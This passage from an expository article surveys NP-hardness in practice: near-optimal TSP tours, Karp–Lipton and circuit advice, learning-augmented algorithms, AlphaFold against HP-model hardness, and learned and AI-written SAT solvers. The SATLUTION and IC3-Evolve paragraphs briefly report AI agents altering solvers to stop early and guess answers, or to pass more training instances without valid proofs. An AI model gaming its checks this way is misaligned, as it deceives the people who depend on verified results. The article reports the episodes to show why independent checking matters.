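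Nagata's program and its main rival, LKH by Keld Helsgaun, are heuristics, so neither guarantees in advance how short a tour it will find. LKH repeatedly removes a few links from a tour and reconnects the pieces in a shorter way. Nagata's program combines parts of different tours. Starting from a collection that included Helsgaun's record tour, it found one 44 metres shorter. A tour from June 2003 was already within 0.083% of the lower bound, and 22 years of work since then have shortened it by only 0.036%.

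Other large instances are similar. According to figures in the University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances*, the best known tours of 33,708 cities in Burma and 71,009 in China are both within 0.03% of optimal. For a chip-design instance with 744,710 points, the university's *LRB744710* lists a tour that Helsgaun found in August 2002, three months after the instance was created. That tour is 0.056% longer than the best one known today.

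Proving that a tour is the shortest possible usually takes far more computing than finding it. In one attempt at such a proof, for a tour of about 20,253 kilometres, the University of Waterloo used 68 years of processor time to reduce the gap between the tour's length and the lower bound from 1,983 metres to 359. The search also happened to find a tour 131 metres (0.0006%) shorter than the original.

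Bill Cook of Waterloo writes in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem* that people commonly take P ≠ NP to mean that realistic examples of the problem can't be solved exactly, which he objects ignores almost 70 years of mathematical work. When Julia Robinson described the problem in 1949, her example of a "moderately large" instance had 50 cities.

### When the last fraction of a percent matters

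Closing a gap of 0.05% is pointless if the errors in the data are larger than that. The World Tour's distances are calculated as if the Earth were a perfect sphere, which can misstate a distance by about 0.5%, ten times the remaining gap. A delivery firm's estimates of tomorrow's traffic are much rougher, so better forecasts would probably save it more than a better solver would.

Small savings matter more when margins are thin, as they are for Gwern's shipping company, or when the sums are large. A fleet that spends a billion dollars a year on fuel would save $500,000 by driving 0.05% less. A lower bound is useful even if nobody finds a better plan, because it shows the most that further searching could save.

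How much a gap matters also depends on whether one counts the links that are cut or those left uncut. Suppose the best division of a network with 1,000 links cuts 990 and leaves 10 uncut. An algorithm with a guarantee of 0.878 cuts at least about 869, so it could leave as many as 131 uncut, about 13 times the minimum. If each uncut link is a conflict between two people on the same team, this is a poor result. OpenAI's manuscripts include a proof that guaranteeing any constant ratio for the number of uncut links is NP-hard, even though the division that minimizes this number also solves Max-Cut.

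In other tasks, a near miss has no value. An assignment that satisfies all but one of a million clauses in a circuit-checking formula shows neither that the circuit has a fault nor that it is safe. A proof with one false step doesn't establish its conclusion, and a timetable that puts two classes in one room at the same time needs repair. For these tasks, approximation algorithms don't avoid the hardness of exact solving, and success depends on whether the instances have structure that a solver can use.

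## What training can add to a fixed computing budget

A neural network does most of its computing during training, which may take months, and then answers each instance in a fixed number of steps, however hard the instance is. A SAT solver instead starts a new search for every formula. Whether training can overcome a worst-case limit depends on what the weights can store and where new instances come from.

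### A trained network as a circuit with advice

A trained network multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order and applies simple functions to the results. Computers store these numbers with a fixed number of digits, so for any one input size, a circuit of logic gates could in principle perform the whole calculation.

Complexity theorists would classify a trained model's weights as "advice", meaning information computed beforehand that depends on the input size but not on the particular input. Only the size of the advice and the time needed to use it count, so training could take a billion years or use a method nobody has invented. A limit on circuits with advice therefore applies to every possible training method.

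Leonard Adleman showed in 1978 that advice can replace a program's random choices. Suppose a program makes random choices and errs with probability below 2^−n on each n-bit input. There are 2^n such inputs, so a random sequence of choices causes, on average, fewer than one error across all of them. Some sequence must therefore cause no errors. Finding it may take an enormous amount of computation, but a program that stores it is right on every n-bit input without further randomness.

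A table of answers is also advice, but for 3-SAT it would be far too large to store. Ten variables allow 960 different clauses and therefore 2^960 (about 10^289) formulas, whereas exhaustive search tries only 1,024 assignments per formula. Maier (2026), in *Knowing the Answer Is Not Solving the Problem*, notes that an exact neural network can also hold the answers for all formulas up to a fixed size, but that the network, too, grows exponentially with that size. A much smaller exact network would have to compress those answers.

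### The Karp–Lipton theorem

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if polynomial-size circuits solved SAT on all inputs, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy classifies questions by how often they alternate between "some" and "every". SAT is on the first level because it is the question of whether some assignment satisfies a formula. A typical second-level question is whether some timetable works for every combination of train delays up to ten minutes. A third-level question is whether some timetable exists such that, for every combination of delays, some change of platforms avoids a conflict. Most theorists believe that every level contains problems missing from the level below. A collapse to the second level would mean that every question in the hierarchy could be expressed with just two alternating terms.

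The proof shows how a small circuit would remove an alternation:

1. Take a question of the form "for every x, does some y pass this check?" For a fixed x, finding y is a SAT problem.
2. A circuit that decides SAT can also find y, by fixing one variable at a time.
3. Replace the question with "does some small circuit find, for every x, a y that passes the check?"
4. If the answer to the original question is "yes", a correct SAT circuit does this. If the answer is "no", some x has no suitable y, so no circuit can produce one.

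The order "every, some" has become "some, every". In the third-level timetable question, the first "some" can now cover both the timetable and the circuit, so only two terms remain.

Even unlimited training therefore probably won't yield a small network that is right on every SAT instance. Running the network a polynomial number of times doesn't help, because the runs together amount to one larger polynomial-size circuit. P ≠ NP alone would not rule out such a network, since small circuits might exist that no fast program can construct. The theorem provides further evidence against one, but nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. The theorem also concerns how network size grows with input size, so it doesn't rule out a network with a trillion weights that is right on every formula with 100 variables.

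VP ≠ VNP is a proved limit on a narrower kind of circuit, one that only adds and multiplies. It holds whatever constants the circuits contain and however someone found them. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof requires circuits for the permanent of an n × n table to have size at least exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c above 0. This equals n^(c × (log n)^(1/3)), so the exponent grows without limit, but very slowly. With natural logarithms and c = 1, it is 1.9 for n = 1,000 and 2.4 for n = 1,000,000. The best known circuits have size about 2^n. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary neural networks because they also compare values, for example to replace negative numbers with zero.

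### Accuracy, first guesses and checkable answers

The Karp–Lipton theorem does not rule out a network that is right on nearly all instances from one source. If a network answers 10,000 fresh instances from that source without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such instances is below about 0.03%.

Stored or learned knowledge can also give a search a good first guess. Maier describes an experiment that Claude ran on random 3-SAT formulas with 40 variables and Darren Hall reported in November 2026. Solving a formula for the first time took 23,733 clause checks, while looking up and checking the stored solution took 170. When one clause had changed, trying the old solution first and then using it as a hint took 1,628 checks, compared with 25,093 from scratch. The old solution still worked in 82% to 96% of these cases, about as expected, since any assignment satisfies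 a random clause with probability 7/8. Nobody has reproduced the figures.

Suppose a guess takes g steps to make and check, succeeds with probability p, and avoids a search of T steps when it succeeds. Trying the guess first takes g + (1 − p)T steps on average, which is less than T whenever p exceeds g/T. With g = 170 and T = 25,093, guessing first saves steps on average if the guess works more than about once in 148 attempts. This calculation leaves out the resources needed to acquire and store the knowledge behind the guess. Maier cites Steven Minton's 1988 warning that storing and applying learned knowledge can use more resources than the knowledge saves.

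If a network proposes a satisfying assignment for a formula, a program can quickly check it against every clause, so it doesn't matter how the network found it. A network can also answer "unsatisfiable" in a fraction of a second, but confirming that answer generally takes a full proof, which may be exponentially long. This difficulty affects circuit checking, where engineers hope for "unsatisfiable" because it means that the circuit has no fault of the kind in question.

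### When the source or size of instances changes

A network can be accurate by using a pattern that has little to do with the problem. Large random 3-SAT formulas with three clauses per variable are almost all satisfiable, and those with six are almost all unsatisfiable. A network trained on these formulas could get nearly all of them right just by counting clauses and variables. Suppose it is then tested on formulas made by choosing an assignment first and keeping only the random clauses that the assignment satisfies. These formulas are all satisfiable, so a network that only counts would be wrong on every one with six clauses per variable.

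A network is more likely to fail on larger instances, even if their source is otherwise the same, because each extra variable is another chance for an error. With an independent 1% chance of error per variable, it gets every variable right in 37% of instances with 100 variables but in almost none with 1,000. A fixed number of steps may also be enough to combine information from all parts of a small instance but not of a large one.

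High accuracy on a fixed source of problems gives little protection against someone searching for failures. Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved in 2005 that if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program for SAT makes errors that another polynomial-time program can find. For infinitely many formula sizes, the second program produces at most three formulas, at least one of which the first program gets wrong. It does this by encoding the question "does the first program err on some formula of this size?" as a SAT formula and running the first program on it.

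### Consistency and robustness

Theorists have developed algorithms that benefit from good predictions without depending on them. In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024, first presented in 2018), Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina measure an algorithm by its competitive ratio, which is the quantity being minimized divided by its lowest possible value in hindsight. The algorithm's consistency is its worst ratio when the prediction is perfect, and its robustness is a ratio it never exceeds, however bad the prediction.

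The main example is ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs b, and the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. If b is 100, a cautious skier rents for 99 days and buys on day 100. In the worst case this costs 199, when buying on the first day would have cost 100. Buying on day b never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight, and no rule without randomness can guarantee a smaller multiple that holds for every b.

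Now suppose the skier has a forecast of the season's length. A skier who trusts it completely buys on the first day if the forecast is at least b, and otherwise always rents. This is optimal when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 50 days and the season lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 100, and a longer season would make the ratio larger.

Kumar and colleagues add a parameter λ between 0 and 1, with smaller values for greater trust. If the forecast is at least b, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ, rounding up in both cases. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, there are three cases to compare:

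- The forecast is long and correct. The skier rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, paying 149 instead of 100. In general, the ratio is at most 1 + λ, or 1.5 here.
- The forecast is long, but the season ends on day 50. The skier has paid 149, whereas renting throughout would have cost 50.
- The forecast is short, but the season is long. The skier buys on day 200 and pays 299 instead of 100.

The second and third cases are the worst possible. In the second, the cost approaches b + λb, compared with a best cost in hindsight (OPT) of λb. In the third, it approaches b + b/λ, compared with an OPT of b. Both give a ratio of 1 + 1/λ, or 3 here. If the forecast is wrong by η days, the ratio is also at most (1 + λ) + η/((1 − λ) × OPT), so an error that is small relative to OPT can raise the ratio only slightly above 1 + λ.

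Choosing the buying day at random from a suitable distribution lowers the average cost. The table gives the guarantees for b = 100. The ratios for the random rule are based on its average cost.

| Trust in the forecast | Fixed rule, perfect forecast | Fixed rule, any forecast | Random rule, perfect forecast | Random rule, any forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.27 | 2.61 |
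| λ = 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.10 | 5.84 |

The limit of 2 comes from not knowing the future, so it would remain even if P equalled NP. A forecast supplies the missing information. In an NP-hard problem such as Max-Cut, the input already contains all the information needed, and the difficulty is computing the answer from it.

### Weak hints for hard problems

In 2023 the theorist Ola Svensson asked whether predictions could also help with computational barriers. Suppose each point in a network comes with a predicted group, which matches a fixed best cut with probability 1/2 + ε. Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues proved in *Max-Cut with ε-Accurate Predictions* (2024) that for every ε above 0, a polynomial-time algorithm can use these predictions to beat the worst-case ratio of 0.878. The prediction errors need only be independent in pairs.

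Following the predictions directly works badly. If each is right 60% of the time, the predictions for the two ends of a link are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16. In either case, they separate the ends if the best cut does. The predictions therefore separate only 52% of the links that the best cut separates, while a coin flip for each point separates 50%.

The algorithm instead combines predictions for many neighbours. Suppose a point has 400 neighbours, all in the other group in the best cut. About 240 of the predictions, give or take ten, will place a neighbour in that group, which is clearly more than the 200 in an even split. Predictions for only four neighbours would give almost no information. In general, a point needs well over 1/ε² links for a reliable estimate. If most of the network's links belong to such points, a linear program can find a division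 that fits the estimates and comes close to the best cut. If points have at most about d links, an older algorithm beats 0.878 by roughly 1/d². Combining the two methods at d ≈ 1/ε² gives a gain over 0.878 of order ε^4, ignoring logarithmic factors.

For predictions that are right 60% of the time, ε^4 is 0.0001. Correct labels for a random fraction ε of the points, with no information about the rest, help much more. The ratio is about 0.858 + 0.142 × (2ε − ε²), where 2ε − ε² is the chance that at least one end of a link has a known label. With 20% of the labels, the ratio is about 0.909. *Improved Approximations for Hard Graph Problems using Predictions* (2025) uses noisy predictions about links instead of points and raises the gain from order ε^4 to order ε².

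None of this contradicts the NP-hardness of beating 0.878, because the algorithms receive the predictions as part of the input. If a polynomial-size network could supply predictions of this quality for every graph, combining it with the algorithm would give a polynomial-size circuit that beats 0.878 on every graph. SAT would then have polynomial-size circuits, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Unless that happens, every polynomial-size network must, on some graphs, do no better than chance or make errors too closely related for the guarantee to apply.

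*CASP* (2026), a paper on approximation algorithms, describes the field as caught between "a predictor too strong to exist and one too weak to use". It proposes using the predictor on an easier problem than the original and checking the results with certificates, so that even completely wrong predictions can't make the final answer incorrect. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the resources needed to obtain predictions, the guarantees and the measured performance separately.

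Hints can also speed up exact search. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Boolean Satisfiability* (Attias, Gao and Reyzin, 2025) assumes that the solver knows the values of a random fraction of the variables in some solution. If it knows 10%, the growth rate for 3-SAT falls from 1.307^n to about 1.22^n, because known values also force the values of other variables. If we ignore smaller factors, 10^15 steps are enough for 174 variables instead of 129, and for 262 if the solver knows 20%. The paper's hardness results assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis, so they lost their support in October 2026.

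Noisy predictions help exact search less. *Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms* (Belova, Dementiev and Sagunov, 2026) studies problems that ask for a subset of a given set, with a prediction of whether each element belongs. If each prediction is right 80% of the time, the search can usually ignore every subset that differs from the predicted one in more than 35% of the elements. For a set of 100 elements, this removes about 99.8% of the candidates but leaves about 2 × 10^27. The predictions must also describe a solution that exists, because searching only near the predicted subset can't prove that there is none.

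### A hard model of protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers had worked for half a century on predicting this shape from the amino acid sequence when AI made its largest advance on the problem.

Theorists study a simplified version called the HP model. Each unit of the chain is either H, which avoids water, or P, which does not. The chain runs along a grid without visiting any point twice. Its energy falls by one for each pair of H units that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. The chain HPPH, for example, has no such pair when it is straight and one when it bends into a square. The task is to find the fold with the lowest energy. On a cubic grid, a chain of 100 units has more than 10^66 possible shapes.

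In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that this problem is NP-hard on a cubic grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat square grid. Berger and Leighton represented a puzzle about packing numbers into bins as a chain of H and P units, in which the H units can form a perfect cube only if the puzzle has a solution. Some people took such results to mean that computers would never predict protein structures well.

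The main test of prediction is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. It is also called CASP but is unrelated to the approximation paper. Entrants predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. The standard score, GDT_TS, has a maximum of 100 and averages the percentages of the chain that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions.

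In 2020 Google DeepMind entered the neural network AlphaFold 2, and the median of each target's best score rose above 90. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, write that AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single protein chains and often matched the accuracy of experiments.

### Why both results hold

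Natural proteins are very unusual among possible chains. A protein that needed an exponentially long search to find its shape would be useless to a cell, so evolution has favoured sequences that fold quickly and reliably. Chains that encode packing puzzles have not been selected this way, and one made in a laboratory would probably get stuck in some other shape before reaching its lowest energy.

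The task is also different, because AlphaFold 2 only has to predict the shape that an experiment would find, and small errors are acceptable. It doesn't have to find the lowest-energy shape or prove that none has lower energy. The two shapes are usually the same, but serpins, a family of proteins that block certain enzymes, work in a shape that is not their most stable one.

Finally, databases contain information that the HP model leaves out. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had already determined. For each new protein, it also uses an alignment of related sequences from other organisms. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often comes with a compensating mutation at the other, so positions that change together are likely to be close. In complexity theory terms, the weights and databases are advice that suits evolved proteins but not every possible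 chain.

The 2024 contest offers some evidence for this last explanation. RNA molecules also fold, but laboratories have determined far fewer of their structures. On 42 RNA targets, almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say RNA may be inherently harder to predict, but they think the shortage of training data is the more likely cause. Complexes of an antibody and its target are also difficult, probably because alignments contain no evolutionary information about how the two fit together.

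It is less clear how much alignments help with single proteins. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that accuracy tended to rise with the diversity of related sequences. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only a minor effect in the same contest, but few of its targets had very little sequence data. AlphaFold can predict the structures of a small fraction of natural proteins without related sequences, so it seems to have learned some general rules of folding.

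### Failures and the position in 2026

In the 2024 contest, the best prediction for every single-protein target had the right overall fold. Accuracy had hardly risen since 2022, probably because most predictions were already as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found much more room for improvement in predicting how several chains fit together. The table summarises the results of all three assessments.

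| Task in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Right overall fold for every target |
| Complexes of several chains | Leading groups reached high accuracy on slightly more than half |
| Antibodies and similar molecules with their targets | Poor scores on three of eight |
| Number of copies of each chain in a complex | Many groups were right for about 70% of targets |
| RNA | Mostly poor without a related known structure |
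| Molecules with several alternative shapes | Generally poor without a related known structure, but few targets |
| Small molecules attached to proteins | Better than older methods, but often below experimental accuracy |

Large proteins were harder than small ones. The assessors evaluated 54 single proteins or parts of proteins, and the best prediction scored below 90 on 21 of them. Only three of those 21 came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids. The scoring method explains part of this effect, since a small error in one place can shift distant parts of a long chain.

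Protein structure predictions can fail when an input differs from the training data. In one case, experimenters had cut a segment out of a long viral protein chain at points where the virus doesn't cut it. Part of this segment probably forms a helix in the natural protein, but in the shortened version it folded back and joined a flat sheet. Most entrants predicted the helix, although a few models, including four of the five from one group, resembled the measured structure. Yuan and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2's predictions change too little in response to cuts and mutations, and such altered sequences often don't exist in nature.

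Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had dissolved the team by August 2026. The public database of more than 200 million predicted structures remained available. John Moult, a co-founder of the contest, said that DeepMind had achieved what it set out to do, but that a "whole string" of related problems was not yet fully solved. These include predicting how proteins change shape as they work and how molecules bind to them.

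The next contest ended in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. These rankings don't show how much accuracy has improved since 2024. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer, estimates the quality of the candidate structures and keeps the best. It therefore adds a search to what the networks learned in training.

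## Learned and AI-written solvers compared with classical ones

Solvers for NP-hard optimisation problems can also combine learning with search. In one design, a neural network outputs a solution directly. In another, it guides the choices in a classical search program that would otherwise be guesses. More recently, language models have begun to write the search programs. The largest measured gains come from these AI-written programs, which are ordinary code and run without a neural network.

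### Networks that output a solution

In 2022 Martin Schuetz, Kyle Brubaker and Helmut Katzgraber published a way to use a graph neural network for the maximum independent set problem, the search for the largest set of points in a graph with no two linked:

1. The network keeps a list of numbers for each point. In each of a few rounds, it updates every point's list using the lists of its neighbours.
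2. After the last round, it gives each point i a value p_i between 0 and 1, where 1 means "choose this point".
3. A formula scores the values. The score is twice the sum of p_i × p_j over all links, minus the sum of all p_i, and lower is better. Choosing a point lowers the score by 1, but choosing both ends of a link raises it by 2.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the score. A program then rounds each value to 0 or 1 and removes any remaining conflicts.

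Suppose three points form a chain, a–b–c, and all values start at 0.5. The score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Lowering b to 0 improves it to −1, and then raising a and c to 1 improves it to −2, the best possible score. The method needs no separate training set because it trains a new network on each graph. Schuetz and colleagues tested it on random graphs in which every point had three or five links. They reported that it matched or beat existing solvers and could handle millions of variables.

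Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared the network with a simple greedy rule that repeatedly chooses the point with the fewest remaining links, then deletes it and its neighbours. On the chain, this rule picks a, deletes b and then picks c. On the random graphs, it found clearly larger sets than the network, and with a million points it was about 10,000 times faster.

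Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied that this comment singled out one unrepresentative problem, since greedy methods naturally do well on sparse graphs. They pointed to graph colouring, where their networks showed potential to beat greedy methods, especially on dense graphs. Results on a single type of graph cannot settle what neural networks can do, but Schuetz and colleagues' original claim about independent sets also relied on sparse random graphs.

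When a system combines a neural network with classical steps, it can be hard to tell how much the network contributes. Böther and colleagues (2022) examined such a system in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*. The network rates the points of a graph, and a tree search uses the ratings to build independent sets. The network was trained on graphs from SATLIB, a collection of SAT problems, but the default version of the system found no independent set for other graphs of the same family.

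The full system also borrowed two steps from KaMIS, a classical solver. The first shrinks the graph with safe rules. For example, a point with only one neighbour can always go into the set, because replacing that neighbour with it never makes the set smaller. The second is a local search that improves a set by small exchanges, such as replacing one chosen point with two others. When Böther and colleagues replaced the network's ratings with random numbers and left the KaMIS steps on, the results were about the same. On the SATLIB graphs, the random version was often faster because it didn't have to run a network.

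*Unrealized Expectations* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer learned methods. None beat KaMIS, even though KaMIS ran on a single ordinary processor and the learned methods used graphics processors. Some did only about as well as the greedy rule.

The widest comparison, *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 machine learning solvers against the best classical ones on eight problems, including routing, scheduling and facility location. The instances came from competitions and public repositories, with up to 10 million cities for the travelling salesman problem and 8 million points for independent set. Earlier tests had mostly used small artificial instances. The learned solvers won in some cases but were generally worse, and the gap widened on larger and more intricately structured instances. The widening with size suggests that their disadvantage is more than a constant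 factor.

### Networks that guide a classical search

An exact solver makes many choices that affect its running time but not the correctness of its answer, so a neural network that makes these choices badly only slows the solver down.

Mixed-integer programs are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers, as in Concorde's model of the travelling salesman problem. To branch, a solver picks one of these variables that has a fractional value, say 2.4, and considers values up to 2 separately from values of 3 or more. Strong branching solves the linear programs for both cases of each candidate variable, then picks the variable that improves the bounds most. This keeps the search small but makes each choice slow.

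In 2019 Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching with much less computation. One of their test problems was set covering, which means choosing the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every element. A random generator produced both the training and the test instances, each with 1,000 sets. The baseline was the default branching rule of SCIP, an academic solver, with restarts and most cutting planes switched off. Each run had a one-hour limit.

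| Elements to cover | Average time, default rule | Average time, learned rule | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (the training size) | 9.0 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 60 seconds | 42 seconds | 1.41 |
| 2,000 | 1,677 seconds | 1,490 seconds | 1.13 |

Doubling the elements from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplied the default rule's running time by 28 and the learned rule's by 35. The network therefore reduced running time by a modest constant factor near its training size, but running time did not grow more slowly with size.

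In 2019, Daniel Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner trained a neural network to predict which variables in a SAT formula occur in an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that can't all be true together. A clause-learning (CDCL) solver normally guesses values first for variables that took part in recent conflicts. Their version periodically replaced these priorities with the network's predictions. On formulas from the 2018 SAT Competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, the network helped the solvers MiniSat and Glucose solve 10% and 11% more formulas, respectively. When the training and test formulas came from the same scheduling application, Glucose solved 20% more within an hour. Both solvers were several years old, so these results don't show that a network would help the best solvers of the time as much.

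A language model can also choose how to split a formula. In a method called cube-and-conquer, a program fixes a few variables in every possible way and gives the resulting smaller formulas to a clause-learning solver. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick these variables, using competition formulas and statistics from solver runs. On 100 hard competition formulas kept out of training, the model succeeded on 53 within five attempts, up from 46 before training. It beat much larger language models but only equalled the best hand-written splitting rule.

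### Language models that write the heuristic

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, uses a language model in a different way. It keeps a collection of programs and improves them in a loop:

1. The system shows the language model some of the best programs so far.
2. The model writes a new version.
3. An evaluator runs the new program on training instances and scores the results.
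4. The system discards programs that crash or give invalid answers, adds the rest to the collection with their scores, and starts again.

One test was online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin before seeing the next. A standard rule, best fit, picks the fullest bin with room for the item. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 45 units free and another has 90. Best fit picks the first and leaves a gap of 5, which few later items can fill. FunSearch found a rule that puts an item in a tight bin only if it fits almost exactly, and otherwise picks a bin with more space.

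With 5,000 random items, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a lower bound on the minimum, while the new rule used 0.68% more. With 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more and the new rule 0.03% more. The training instances had 5,000 items from the same distribution, so the rule also worked well on much larger instances from that distribution. Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart found in 2025 that, on a broad range of other bin-packing benchmarks, most heuristics written by language models generalised poorly compared with simple classical rules.

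DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the system that found the gadgets for the travelling salesman limit, extends this loop from single functions to complete files of up to a few hundred lines. Google used it to write a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator on records of past workloads, and Google then checked the best one on more recent workloads. Google reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources, compared with the rule it replaced.

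Early attempts to improve SAT solvers with AI brought limited gains. *AutoSAT* used language models to rewrite heuristics in a clause-learning solver. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas but beat Kissat, a much stronger solver, on only four. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) improved the PAR-2 score of the widely used solver Z3 by 11%. PAR-2 is the average running time, with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit.

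### SATLUTION and the SAT Competition

SATLUTION applies the loop to entire solvers, with tens of thousands of lines of code in hundreds of files. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) started it with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one AI agent planned changes and another wrote the code. The new solver first had to compile and handle 115 simple formulas. It then ran on harder formulas with known answers, and an external program checked every satisfying assignment and every proof of unsatisfiability. Solvers that passed these tests ran on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, which took about an hour on 800 computing nodes. Over 70 cycles, these runs would take about six years on a single node.

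The checks mattered because fast solvers can be wrong. In a trial of 20 cycles without fixed rules for the agents, seven cycles failed and eight made the solver much slower. Some of the agents' changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) applies a similar loop to a program for verifying hardware. One AI-written change would have let the program solve nine more training instances, and only the requirement for valid proofs kept the system from adopting it.

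Yu and colleagues then tested the evolved solvers on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition, which had not been used to evolve them. With 5,000 seconds per formula, the best one solved 347. On the same machines, the competition's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 331. SATLUTION was not an official entry. The test set was fairly close to the training set, since both came from the same competition and, according to Codel and colleagues, only 184 of the 2025 formulas were new submissions.

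AI had already helped to write AE-Kissat-MAB, the first of the 2025 winners, although Yu and colleagues call those winners "human-designed". In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe using three language models to improve existing versions of Kissat: one to analyse strategies, one to propose new ones and one to write the code. The main change in AE-Kissat-MAB was to a single function that controls restarts. In the official results, it won because it found solutions to more formulas than Kissat-public did (173 against 163), although it proved slightly fewer formulas unsatisfiable (154 against 158).

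Like other solve rates, these counts don't show whether solving time grows more slowly with instance size. SATLUTION's changes included new ways to choose between heuristics, more compact data structures and BreakID, an existing tool that removes symmetries. Of these, only removing symmetries can get around the exponential lower bounds for resolution.

The SAT Competition created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in its 2026 rules. These solvers can win awards in their own categories but not the regular prizes.

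### A separate solver for each kind of formula

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had AI agents write separate solvers from scratch for 189 families of formulas, which contained 31,809 formulas from more than twenty years of SAT competitions. For each family, an agent using the model GPT-5.6 Sol saw a random 80% of the formulas and had two hours to work. The other 20% served as the test. The baseline for each family was whichever of the four overall competition winners from 2023 to 2026 did best on the training formulas. Each run had a limit of 600 seconds.

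The specialists scored better than the baseline on 121 of the 189 families. Their PAR-2 scores were 12 times better by geometric mean over all families, or five times better with the time to check the answers included. Checking time sometimes cancelled the gain. In one family it took the specialist from 917 times better to more than three times worse, because its proofs were quick to produce but slow to check. An unsolved formula counts as 1,200 seconds, so the ratios reflect the number of formulas solved as well as speed.

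These ratios don't measure how running time grows with problem size either, but the specialists' methods give some indication of it. About 61% of the specialists built solutions or proofs directly from the structure of the original problem, and only 16% relied on clause learning alone. One specialist recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable because the rooks would need more rows than the board has. Plain clause learning takes exponential time on this kind of counting problem, as it does on the pigeonhole formulas, so the specialist changes how running time grows on a family like this.

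A fivefold speed-up helps much less when running time still grows at the same rate. On the hardest random 3-SAT formulas, it would let a solver handle only about 53 more variables in the same time.

The specialists used no new algorithms. The agents worked out what a formula represented and chose suitable known methods. General solvers can't easily do this, because translating a problem into clauses hides its structure. Researchers are also studying how to recover that structure as a separate problem. According to SAtRes, a July 2026 workshop included work by J. Fichte and colleagues on AI agents that reconstruct the original model from a plain formula.

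A specialist solver can fail when formulas come from a slightly different source. On a family of graph-colouring formulas, one specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the baseline because the test set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, and the training set had none. Without that formula, the specialist scored better than the baseline. Most specialists reject formulas from other families, and a separate program checks every answer, so a bad specialist usually wastes time instead of giving a wrong result. When Green and colleagues ran the specialists on one another's families, the checker found one error, in a solver that read long lines in pieces and sometimes lost a minus sign between two pieces, which turned "not x" into "x".

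An average specialist cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. In simulations, making one was the best choice for most families of formulas once there were more than about 2,000 formulas to solve. The specialists did less well when Green and colleagues installed them in five existing software systems for tasks such as comparing circuits and managing software packages. On new inputs, only two of the five beat the systems' own solvers. Some of those solvers had advantages that the specialists lacked, such as reusing work from one formula to the next.

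Green and colleagues also report that a general solver built from more than a hundred early specialized ones won "the SAT track" at the 2026 competition. They presumably mean the ranking for satisfiable formulas, because they list a different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the overall winner.

### AI-written solvers for other problems

AI agents have also produced a leading solver for formulas that combine logic with linear inequalities. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes one that an agent wrote over about a month, with no code written by people. It solved more benchmark problems than OpenSMT, the 2026 competition winner in this category, under both 30-second and 20-minute time limits. The comparison somewhat favours the new solver because its settings were tuned automatically while OpenSMT used its defaults. The agent may also have reproduced code from existing solvers in its training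 data.

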